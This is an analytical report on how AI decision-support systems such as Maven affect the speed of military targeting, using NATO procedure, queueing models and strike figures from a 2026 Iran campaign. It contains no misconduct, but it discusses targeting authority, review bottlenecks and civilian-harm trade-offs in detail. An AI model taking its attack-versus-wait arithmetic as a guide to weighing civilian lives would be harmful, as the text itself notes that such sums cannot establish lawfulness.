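# Decision speed and political will in military operations supported by AI intelligence

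## The stages between a piece of intelligence and an authorised act

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports, and to turn them into assessments, lists of possible targets and options for a commander. Software that does this without using force is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS). It can do in minutes some work that used to take analysts hours. Force is used only if someone trusts the result, someone with the right authority approves, and weapons or troops are within reach. Leaders must also have the political will, meaning the readiness to order an action and accept its consequences. Time-to-decision is the time from the first usable intelligence to an authorised order to act or not to act.

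### A vehicle beside a barn

Suppose NATO is at war with a state that has mobile ballistic missiles. A member country's satellite photographs a long, eight-wheeled vehicle next to a barn, a few hundred metres from a village. It could be a fuel tanker or a transporter erector launcher, a truck that carries a missile, tips it upright and fires it. Most of the offices and rules that follow come from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, its 2021 manual for choosing and attacking targets.

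Either an imagery analyst detects the vehicle or an AI-DSS flags it for an analyst. Both need a recent image and a reason to search this road rather than another. Intelligence staff provide that reason beforehand by mapping where launchers are likely to appear. Analysts then compare the image with earlier ones, radio intercepts and reports from people on the ground until they can state what the vehicle is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. This is very quick for an obvious military object. It takes more time and sensors when the object is complex or close to civilian buildings, as this one is.

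The next stage is target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is accurate and still current. NATO's nearest equivalent is quality control, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one level of command above the task force. The commander also needs positive identification, which means reasonable certainty about the target's function and location. This can require several sensors. For a guided weapon, certified staff must also measure the target's exact coordinates. In 2021 NATO had no such capability of its own and relied on member states for it.

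A legal adviser then asks whether the vehicle is a military objective, whether the expected harm to the villagers would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether a different weapon or time would spare them. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The adviser can send the case back to the analysts for more intelligence, but the commander remains responsible for the attack. The review also covers the rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom forces may use force. Under NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's manual on the conduct of operations, commanders at any level may request a change to these rules, but only the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, can authorise one.

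Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a given target, and it is held by a named level of command. In a sample table in the targeting manual, that level varies with the target. The head of a component command, such as the air component, may approve an attack on a high-threat surface-to-air missile system. Attacking a loaded Scud launcher requires approval from the commander of the whole joint task force, and attacking the enemy's political leadership requires approval from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). The entry for launchers also includes a standing instruction to attack at once, with any available asset, if the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure. Holders of the authority may delegate it to a lower level if the plan permits.

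NATO's North Atlantic Council approves categories of target in advance, along with a permitted level of collateral damage. A launcher that meets both conditions needs no new political decision, and ministers may never hear about it. If it falls outside the approved categories, or if the damage estimate exceeds the task force commander's limit, the request goes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) and perhaps to the Council. Separately, the headquarters representative of the country that owns the aircraft can veto that country's part in the attack or refer the target home for clearance.

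Meanwhile, somebody has to get a weapon into position. This takes either an aircraft with the right bomb and enough fuel or a rocket battery in range, and the airspace must be clear of friendly traffic. Commanders who are confident in their intelligence can post aircraft near likely hiding places beforehand, so positioning often happens during the legal and command stages.

The crew carrying out the attack has the last chance to stop it. The crew should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. To do this, it needs a current view of the target and a way to break off the attack. A pilot may have both until the bomb is released, and for a few seconds longer with some guided bombs. An artillery crew usually has neither once its rocket is in the air.

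### The kill chain, and two kinds of targeting

Military staffs usually describe an attack like this one as a kill chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Fixing a target means establishing its exact position and how long it will remain open to attack, and assessing means checking afterwards whether the attack worked. The American manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), uses these steps for targets that come up at short notice. NATO adds "exploit", for opportunities the attack creates.

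The kill chain's list of steps is an uneven guide to delay because it puts the rules of engagement, the collateral damage limits, the choice of forces and the final approval into one step, "target". Find, fix, track and engage are mostly work with sensors and weapons. An army can therefore make the sensor steps much faster and still keep its aircraft waiting for the same approval.

The kind of targeting determines how much of the waiting falls on the day itself. In deliberate targeting, staff choose and check targets in advance, and forces attack them at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting handles targets that staff found too late to include in the planned cycle, or that changed too late, and it usually works within the current 24 hours. The launcher has features of both. Planners expected launchers and settled beforehand who could approve an attack and on what terms, but they could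 not have known that one would be in this barn.

Self-defence falls outside both. A NATO unit under actual or imminent attack may defend itself without waiting for target engagement authority, and the alliance's rules of engagement do not limit that right.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI-DSS, such as the Maven Smart System that NATO bought in 2025, can help at most of these stages. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes three functions of such software: describing (flagging the vehicle in the image), predicting (estimating where it will drive next) and recommending (proposing a weapon). Blanchard and Bruun judge that using such software to set a campaign's overall goals is still more an aspiration than a practice.

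Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It is used only in carrying out an attack. It does not need to contain AI, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons.

If an autonomous weapon misidentifies the tanker as a launcher, it attacks the tanker, whereas the same error by an AI-DSS does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how well the person checks the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can reduce the person to a passive approver.

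The American Patriot air-defence system can count as either decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on how its crew has set it and what orders they have. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system fires without the operator.

### Speed for a gun crew, a headquarters and a cabinet

Much of the enthusiasm for AI in this work draws on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised it for fighter pilots in one-on-one combat. He held that a pilot could dominate the fight by noticing a change, making sense of it, choosing a response and carrying it out faster than the opponent. "Orient" means making sense of the change, which draws on the pilot's experience, training and culture.

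Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop scales up from a pilot's decisions to strategy. A campaign involves many people in interdependent loops that run at different speeds, and pressure to act quickly can lead to a strategic decision based on a bad observation. Daniels adds that acting at the most advantageous moment may be better than acting as soon as possible, and that the enemy may not reason in the same way. Some of the technical complaints, such as those about the limits of image recognition, concern an earlier generation of AI, but the objection about scale remains more relevant because it concerns organisations.

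Faster software can widen the mismatch. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes a decision cycle in which machines do the early observing and orienting while people decide at human pace. An assessment can then become outdated before anyone carries out the decision, just as the vehicle at the barn may leave before the approval arrives.

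*Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE), assigns speed to the sensor and the shooter, and tempo to the operational and strategic levels. A gun crew needs speed because it has only minutes after receiving coordinates to fire before the target launcher drives off. Tempo is the rhythm of a headquarters' decisions relative to the enemy's. Staff need to give the commander a sound assessment before the next set of orders goes out, and delivering it six hours early may gain little over delivering it one hour early. A cabinet has to decide before an option disappears, because a port has closed or the other side's troops have crossed the border. Ministers who decide the day before that happens may have lost nothing by taking their time.

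The centre also holds that compressing the decision itself changes nothing at the operational level, which is too strong a claim. In NATO's sample table, the commander of the joint task force, an operational-level officer, approves an attack on a loaded launcher, so the time that officer spends deciding is part of the gun crew's kill chain. Speed and tempo are fully separate only where the unit that attacks also has the authority to attack.

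### Hodges's three speeds

Ben Hodges, a retired US lieutenant general, describes the same problem for armies rather than a single launcher. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he argues that deterring Russia depends on speed of recognition, decision and assembly, meaning how fast the alliance sees a threat, agrees to respond and gathers its forces.

Recognition corresponds to the stages from detection to verification, but the evidence is less clear. Hodges gives the example of a dockworkers' strike in a Baltic port that Russian intelligence officers have engineered as a pretext. A customs agent or border guard may well notice such a threat before any satellite does. Decision corresponds to the approvals, but every member government must consent. Hodges also sees a political reluctance to let operational commanders decide even on movements. Assembly corresponds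 to getting the aircraft into range, but armoured vehicles are hard to move across Europe and have many rivers to cross.

The authorised act at the barn is an attack, whereas Hodges wants forces to move early enough to prevent one. Those forces therefore have to start assembling in peacetime or before a crisis, on evidence that would not justify opening fire. Moving a brigade is an easier decision than bombing because governments can recall the brigade. But the other side can watch it move, and Hodges cautions against provoking Russia unnecessarily.

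### Four reasons for delay

If nobody has ordered the attack on the launcher by noon, the cause may be a lack of information, authority or forces, or it may be unwillingness to attack. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | At the barn | Across an alliance | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Cloud covers the site, and analysts cannot tell a launcher from a tanker | Nobody has connected the port strike with Russian intelligence | Another sensor or source, better analysis |
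| Missing authority | The officer on duty may not approve this type of target | A commander may not move troops without governments' consent | A decision higher up, or earlier delegation |
| Missing forces | No aircraft with a suitable weapon is in range | Tanks are on the wrong side of a river | Transport, bridges, stocks, forces already in place |
| Unwillingness | The commander has all of the above and holds back | Governments know enough and are able to act, but do not want the consequences | A change in political will |

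An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) helps most directly with missing information. It can also match available weapons to targets, which helps when forces are scarce, but it cannot move a tank across a river or give an officer powers not granted in the plan. Unwillingness is the hardest of the four obstacles to recognise from outside. A leader who does not want to act can always ask for one more image, and the request looks just like a need for information. The leader's response once the image arrives is better evidence of whether they are willing to act.

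A NATO C2COE conference summary calls the alliance's inherited command structures "too slow and hierarchical", but delay can be a safeguard as well as a fault. It depends on whether anyone uses the time for something that could change the decision. An hour's delay is a safeguard if a drone takes a second look and finds that the suspected launcher is a fuel tanker, but a fault if the file sits unread while a launcher drives away.

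For time-sensitive targets, NATO tries to save time and keep the checks by doing much of the work beforehand, through rehearsed procedures, a table of authorities and agreed limits on damage. The drawback is that the people who set those limits were thinking about launchers in general, without the knowledge of the village that only the people on duty that morning have.

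## How the delays add up

In this invented example, a report about a possible target goes through four stages in sequence, taking 24 hours in total. Analysis takes 10 hours, verification (target vetting and positive identification) takes 2, authorisation (the legal review and the commander's approval) takes 6, and getting an aircraft into position takes another 6. An AI-DSS then makes the analysis 60 times faster, cutting it to 10 minutes.

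### Stages in series

| Stage | Before | Share of total | After | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 10 h | 42% | 10 min | 1% |
| Verification | 2 h | 8% | 2 h | 14% |
| Authorisation | 6 h | 25% | 6 h | 42% |
| Positioning | 6 h | 25% | 6 h | 42% |
| Total | 24 h | | about 14.2 h | |

Making one stage 60 times as fast cuts the total time by 41%. That is a large gain, but the whole sequence is only 1.7 times as fast. Authorisation takes as long as before and its share of the total rises from 25% to 42%, so a commander who wants to go faster still will probably try to shorten it next.

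Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper about computers with many processors. If only a share p of the work can be made N times faster, the whole job goes S times faster, where S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N). Here p is 10/24 and N is 60, so S is 1.69. However large N becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.71 here. Reducing the analysis time to zero would therefore save only another 10 minutes, while halving the authorisation stage would save three hours.

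*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people do with AI agents, where adding agents cannot speed up the human judgement that new problems require. The analogy with a headquarters is good but incomplete. The slow part is partly a matter of policy in a headquarters, because commanders can delegate authority or drop a check, while in Amdahl's case it is a property of the program. The formula also does not distinguish an hour of careful legal review from an hour in an unread inbox.

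The choice of end point also affects the result. Time-to-decision ends at the authorised order, so in this example it falls from 18 hours to about 8.2, a cut of 55%. A vendor could correctly quote that figure while an air force using a different end point correctly quoted 41%.

Stages can also overlap. If the aircraft takes off when approval is requested, positioning and authorisation run at the same time, and the attack can come after 8.2 hours instead of 14.2. Some flights will be wasted because the commander refuses the target. Once the two stages overlap, cutting authorisation from six hours to one saves no time unless the aircraft also arrives sooner.

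Real planning has overlaps of this kind. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the American military's 72-hour joint air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's flying orders. Setting objectives takes 12 hours, developing the target list 24, choosing weapons and allocating aircraft 30, and writing and sending out the orders 6. Flying starts 12 hours later. These times add up to 84 hours, but the cycle takes 72 because planners start choosing weapons 12 hours before the target list is finished.

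The three stages that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say AI could speed up, from the target list to the orders, take up 48 hours of the 72-hour cycle. Their count of 60 hours includes a 12-hour overlap twice. If software did all three stages instantly, the cycle would still take 24 hours. Instant target development alone would save 12 hours rather than 24, because weapons planning already runs during the other 12. Software might allocate the aircraft in minutes, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect people to need a few hours to check and revise the plan. The whole step now takes 12 to 18 hours.

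Mobile targets allow far less time than this. *Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) reports that the US Air Force wanted to be able to strike them in under 10 minutes. An officer named Leaf told the magazine that satellite-guided weapons could do it, and that the key was eliminating time "that is administrative in nature", for example by sending data straight from one machine to another. Removing that sort of delay leaves human judgement intact. But a six-hour authorisation fits into 10 minutes only if officers have done nearly all of it in advance or leave most of it out.

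### More targets than reviewers

A headquarters can also use faster analysis to find more targets instead of attacking the same ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly uses Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's, to argue that with AI agents, extra capacity may be better used to do more routine work in the same time. But each extra target a headquarters finds needs a review.

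In another invented case, software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a team needs 30 minutes to review each one. The reviews take 500 hours of work, so finishing them in a day would require 21 teams working without a pause. A headquarters with five teams has only 120 team-hours a day, or 7.2 minutes for each target.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the general condition that the number of items multiplied by the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some items go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and academic journals, and cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones. Patent examiners do quite different work from targeting staff, but the incentive is similar if approving a file takes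 less effort than rejecting it with reasons.

Thin review also makes its own failures harder to see. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers with 30 minutes catch 40 of them, while reviewers with 7.2 minutes catch 20. The number of wrong targets that get through triples from 10 to 30, yet the headquarters' records show half as many errors, because they include only the errors that reviewers caught. Someone reading those records could easily conclude that the software had improved.

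Naito prefers to limit what enters the queue, because hiring reviewers only postpones the problem if submissions keep growing at a compound rate. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. That part of the argument assumes that the institution has to accept whatever outsiders send. A headquarters planning its own attacks can decide how many candidates the software puts forward, so any overload of its reviewers is the result of a choice. Air defence is an exception, because the enemy decides how many targets arrive.

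Delays become serious well before demand reaches capacity. A team might complete two reviews an hour on average, with requests arriving at random and some reviews taking longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (service rate − arrival rate). With 1.5 requests an hour, that is two hours, with an average of three requests waiting or under review. With 1.9 requests an hour, it is ten hours, with an average of 19 requests. Increasing the workload by about a quarter therefore makes the delay five times as long. The eight extra hours would cancel most of the 9.8 hours that faster analysis saved in the first example. At two or more requests an hour, the average delay keeps growing.

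The delay arises because candidates arrive irregularly and reviews vary in length. A team with nothing to do at 3 a.m. cannot save that hour for the rush at 6 a.m., and the closer it runs to capacity, the longer it takes to recover from each rush. If every review took exactly half an hour, the ten hours would fall to a little over five. The delay would be longer than the simple formula predicts if the software delivered candidates in batches.

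Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work with a more general formula, in which the average wait before work starts is the product of three terms:

wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × mean handling time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much handling times vary. AI can do harm through the second term. In their example, which uses assumed values, a person needs about an hour for each task, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that later takes a long time to repair. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the variability rises more than twelvefold. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the AI-assisted team has the longer queue.

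With one task every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, but quicker handling makes up almost all of the difference. AI relieves a team that is already overloaded only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time the job would take by hand, regardless of how fast the software produces its draft.

The office model also fits targeting worst in its treatment of repair, because staff cannot correct an attack on the wrong house by redoing the work. Some targets do return to the list, since a battle damage assessment (BDA) may find that the bomb missed, or wrongly report that it did. *Stochastic and deterministic models of targeting, with Dynamic and Error-Prone BDA* therefore treats targeting as a queue of several stages with faulty damage assessment.

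Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how a rational reviewer behaves as the queue grows. Each minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so the reviewer checks only those that look risky enough to justify the delay. In one of their worked cases, as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the perceived chance of error needed to prompt a check rises from about 11% to 33%. Scrutiny therefore falls just when more drafts need it, even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting of the machine. The threshold falls as the consequences of a missed error become more serious, which should help in targeting, provided the reviewer feels those consequences as keenly as the pressure of the queue. A commander could prevent the drift by setting a minimum review time, but would then have to accept a longer queue or fewer targets.

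### How long a location stays true

While a file waits, the target may leave. This can be described simply with a half-life: if a launcher's location has a half-life of 12 hours, the chance that the launcher is still there after t hours is 0.5 raised to the power t/12. That chance is 25% after the original 24 hours, about 44% after 14.2 hours with faster analysis, and 62% after 8.2 hours if the aircraft is also already on its way during the approval. On these invented figures, the faster analysis adds 19 percentage points and the earlier take-off, which needs no AI, adds another 18.

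A half-life is accurate only if the launcher's chance of leaving in the next hour stays the same however long it has been there. But crews may move at dusk, after firing or when a fuel truck arrives. An analyst who knows the crew's habits can predict its departure much better than the formula can. If the crew leaves at dusk, a commander who relies on the average may repeatedly order evening strikes on a barn the launcher has already left.

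The average length of the kill chain is misleading too. *Modeling Kill Chains Probabilistically* (2020) notes that planners often predict whether an attack will succeed by comparing a fixed estimate of the chain's length with a fixed estimate of how long the target stays vulnerable. The paper replaces both numbers with probability distributions. Suppose a launcher will stay in place for exactly 15 hours and the chain takes 14.2 hours on average. A planner comparing only these two numbers would expect the attack to succeed. But if the chain's length has a standard deviation of three hours, the aircraft will arrive too late about four times in ten.

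Delays add up differently for a fixed site. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army moved out three years ago and a clinic moved in. The recorded location is still correct, but the description has been wrong for three years. Cutting ten hours from the analysis would not correct that error. It may make the file look more current than it is, because the assessment carries today's date while the only evidence of the building's use is years old. A new observation would help, but somebody has to request it.

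Speed can still matter for fixed sites when priorities change. Staff close the target list for the American air tasking cycle 36 hours before flying begins, and adding dozens of targets after that disrupts the assignment of aircraft, tankers and escorts throughout the plan. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks's frustration during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when known targets that had become urgent had to wait three or four days. A faster cycle would have let him strike them sooner, but it would not have made the information about them more accurate.

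Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky (2003), in *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, combine the queue and the departing target in one model. Targets arrive at random, a single team deals with them one at a time, and each target disappears after a random period. The team has to decide how long to spend on each. In one example, with an hour as the unit of time, a target appears about every 63 minutes and stays for an hour on average. The team can choose between three procedures:

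| Time spent on each target | Chance of success if the target stays | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 80% | 42% |
| 15 min | 70% | 53% |
| 9 min | 60% | 51% |

The most reliable procedure gives the worst overall result, because too many targets leave while waiting for it or before it is finished. The fastest procedure comes close to the best result, and a cruder approximation in the same paper puts it slightly ahead. The best amount of time to spend depends on how quickly targets arrive and leave, so these results don't support a general argument for acting fast or slowly.

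Once a team is overloaded, the order in which it handles tasks also matters. In one simulation by Gaver and colleagues with far more tasks than the team could handle, taking them in order of arrival earned 4% of the possible reward. A rule that compared the reward from each task with what the team would lose while working on it earned 12.5%. At light loads the two methods did equally well. Software can sort a queue this way without shortening anyone's review.

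The model leaves out the harm a failure can do, which matters a great deal here. It treats every failure only as a lost target and scores it zero, whether the bomb fell in an empty field or on a family.

### Attack now or check first

Suppose a commander is 90% sure that the vehicle at the barn is a launcher. Destroying a launcher has a value of 1, and attacking the wrong vehicle has a value of −C. The commander can attack now or order a check that will show for certain whether the vehicle is a launcher. There is a 70% chance that the vehicle will still be there when the check is complete. These figures are invented as well.

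Attacking now is worth 0.9 − 0.1C on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, because the commander then attacks only if the vehicle has stayed and is a launcher. Waiting is therefore better when C exceeds 2.7. When C exceeds 9, attacking now is worse than never attacking.

The threshold is sensitive to how long the check takes. With the 12-hour half-life, a check of about six hours leaves a 70% chance of finding the vehicle still there. A drone that could complete the check in half an hour would leave a 97% chance, and waiting would then be better for any C above about 0.26. The same technology that allows a faster attack can therefore also greatly reduce the risk of losing the vehicle while checking, if commanders use it that way.

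Other changes to the calculation favour attacking. It assigns no harm to a launcher that escapes, but the launcher may later fire at a city. If an escape does as much harm as a successful attack does good, the threshold doubles to 5.4.

No real check is perfect, and how many errors it catches depends largely on the evidence it uses. If two analysts each make an error one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same vehicle only one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same out-of-date map, they are wrong together nearly one time in ten, and the second opinion adds confidence without adding information. In the example, a check that catches 80% of errors raises the threshold for waiting from 2.7 to about 3.1. One that catches only 20%, perhaps because it uses the same image and software as the first assessment, raises it to about 6.1, so waiting for a second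 look at the same evidence often gains little.

Working through such a sum can help a staff see which assumption its advice rests on, and it adds some precision to Daniels's point that a quicker decision is not necessarily a better one. The sum cannot show whether an attack is lawful, because it lets a sufficiently valuable target outweigh any risk of error. A launcher worth ten times as much would justify a mistake ten times as harmful. Under the law, the commander weighs the advantage of hitting the vehicle against the harm to the villagers only if the vehicle first qualifies as a military objective. If it does not, the attack is unlawful however far the advantage would outweigh the harm.

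The probabilities are also less reliable than they look. The commander's 90% may be a software confidence score, an analyst's impression or a record of past cases, and only the last measures how often such judgements are right. C is even less reliable, because setting it at 2.6 or 2.8 requires someone to decide how many launchers a family in the village is worth. The family has no part in the calculation and receives none of the benefit.

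Over 1,000 attacks at 90% certainty, about 100 would hit the wrong thing, yet the sum would still justify the policy if C were low enough. Daniels notes that governments and international bodies have asked for human control partly so that a person remains liable for a targeting error. That person has to account for the particular house the bomb hit, and cannot do so by pointing to the roughly 900 attacks that hit the right target.

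## What AI speeds up in intelligence and targeting

Much of the public evidence on how much time AI saves in targeting is American, and a large part of it concerns one AI-DSS, the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since turned it into a general tool for finding targets, choosing weapons and passing on orders. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (the top-level headquarters that run operations) held licences for it.

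### What Maven would do at the barn

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-DSS by six functions. It takes in data, generates information for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares data with other headquarters, and connects to older military software. Other armed forces have comparable systems, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

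If Maven were handling the suspected launcher beside the barn, it would first take in satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and written reports, and link those about the same place. Its computer vision software would recognise the vehicle in the images and mark it for an analyst to examine. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* that without Maven, the army teams who coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite images. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" and now have one.

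Maven generates a different view of the same data for each job. An artillery officer sees likely threats in order of priority, with the units best placed to attack them. Since late 2024 the system has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. A user can ask for a list of all missile batteries ranked by importance, for example, and after an attack the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Hvylya quotes Ben Van Roo, the head of a defence software firm, as saying that the military has usually used such models for chat and search, "essentially summarizing information". The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

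Maven also proposes a way to carry out the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Once an officer approves, Maven sends the target data and the order to the artillery's fire-control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. It can restrict what each user sees by security clearance, which helped NATO members join an American exercise in 2023. Users can also redesign the workflow so steps run in parallel.

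Much of the time saved comes from ordinary data engineering. An analyst who no longer has to search nine systems saves time whether or not any of them uses machine learning. Maven also sends the analyst's request for approval to the commander, so it arrives sooner, though the commander still needs as long as before to read it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US history. This is the best-known measurement of Maven, and it comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the corps developed the system. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice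 targets.

The comparison is between the numbers of staff needed for roughly equal performance, so it does not mean that Maven made targeting a hundred times faster. The two numbers may also cover different groups, since the 20 are the members of a cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported one. At least 21 companies supplied software for the exercises, and their engineers are not among the 20.

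Practice targets also don't hide or shoot back, and no civilians live near them. Probasco left out operational details because the system is in service, so the comparison doesn't include minutes per target, a rate of wrong identifications or an estimate of civilian harm. In their 2026 study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco state the result more strongly, writing that 20 soldiers in 2022 accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, which a reader could easily mistake for a wartime result. Even if the true ratio were only ten to one, the saving in labour would be very large.

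The corps's own officers have been more restrained. The corps's first test of Maven, in 2020, did not go especially well. Brigadier General John Cogbill, a deputy commander, later said that a "target pass" took less than a minute, C4ISRNET reports, but the significance of that figure depends on when the timing starts and ends. According to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Cogbill gave the system a "C".

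Army leaders also hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the 20 people in the cell shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Suggested, approved and struck in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran. The Pentagon called its part Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Lopez, 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). News reports soon linked that number to Maven. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says the military used the AI "in order to strike" those targets.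 Readers could easily conclude from such reports that software picked 1,000 targets in a day.

Two of the Post's sources, in a passage reproduced on skybrian-links, said that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, during planning for a possible war. The totals from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, count targets struck, so they don't show how many suggestions officers approved or rejected. A target struck may also be the wrong one, as a primary school in Minab was on the first day.

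Caine said the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. The Israeli military said it had spent thousands of hours building a target bank with the Americans. Ships, aircraft and supplies had been moving into the region for 30 days. President Trump gave the final order on the afternoon of 27 February, and the first strikes came at 1.15 the next morning, Washington time. On the first day, forces already in place therefore used up a stock of prepared targets.

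Later totals support this reading. They come from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for 12 March, its sheet for 28 March, and a White House count that Klare cites. The daily averages are rough because the totals are rounded.

| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
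| 1 day | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 days | more than 1,250 | 250 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 430 |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 220 |

The second day's rate was about a quarter of the first day's. The average of 430 a day over the next 11 days is a better guide to the pace the headquarters could sustain, though it also depended on aircraft, weapons and how many worthwhile targets remained. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds no precedent for such a rate of precision strikes in modern American history. It says AI seemingly made the rate possible, but that the degree of human oversight remains unclear. If each target had a half-hour review, 430 a day would keep nine teams busy around the clock. A large headquarters could manage that, so the tempo alone does not prove that the checks were cursory.

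Figures on the pace of strikes also need careful reading. Stanley declared under oath that AI had helped the military send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. Stanley made the statement in a lawsuit over pollution from a data centre owned by xAI, and Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran* reports that it concerned a government version of xAI's model, Grok. The figure does not show how much Grok contributed compared with planners or other software. Strikes and targets must also be counted separately, because one target can be struck more than once. By 11 March Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so comparing Israeli strikes with American targets would overstate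 the Israeli tempo.

On the same day, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He was referring to sifting large amounts of data, and he also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. The claim is plausible for searching and sorting, since an analyst might need a day to find every report that mentions one radar, while software can do it almost at once. Faster searching does not show that time-to-decision also fell to seconds.

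### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Finding targets quickly is of limited use if the aircraft are already committed elsewhere. The 72-hour timeline of the American air tasking cycle dates from the Vietnam War. The next table lists each stage, how many hours before the start of flying it occurs, and the help that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect from AI.

| Hours before flying | Work | Result | Possible help from AI |
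|---|---|---|---|
| 72–60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives | Air operations directive | Outside their study |
| 60–36 | Develop, propose and rank targets | Prioritised target list | One current list instead of many spreadsheets and slides |
| 48–18 | Choose weapons for each target | Air battle plan | Gathers the facts, while people choose |
| 48–18 | Assign and schedule aircraft | Master air attack plan | Drafts the schedule in minutes |
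| 18–12 | Write and send detailed orders | Air tasking order, special instructions, airspace order | Writes the documents almost at the push of a button |
| During the 24 hours of flying | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Sorties | Existing tools already help |
| During and after flying | Assess the results | Damage assessment | Maven already helps, and language models could speed it up |

Target development is slow partly because staff do it in Excel and PowerPoint. Security classification and poor communications often force each headquarters to edit its own copy of the target list. Someone then has to reconcile the copies, and an error can be lethal. For example, if analysts move a building to the no-strike list, a planner using yesterday's file may still send an aircraft to strike it. A single shared list would save time and reduce that risk.

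Assigning aircraft is the best candidate for automation because it is the main reason late targets disrupt the plan. Parcel companies such as FedEx and UPS already use software to rework large delivery schedules when urgent packages arrive. Dynamic targeting can't replace automated assignment, because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

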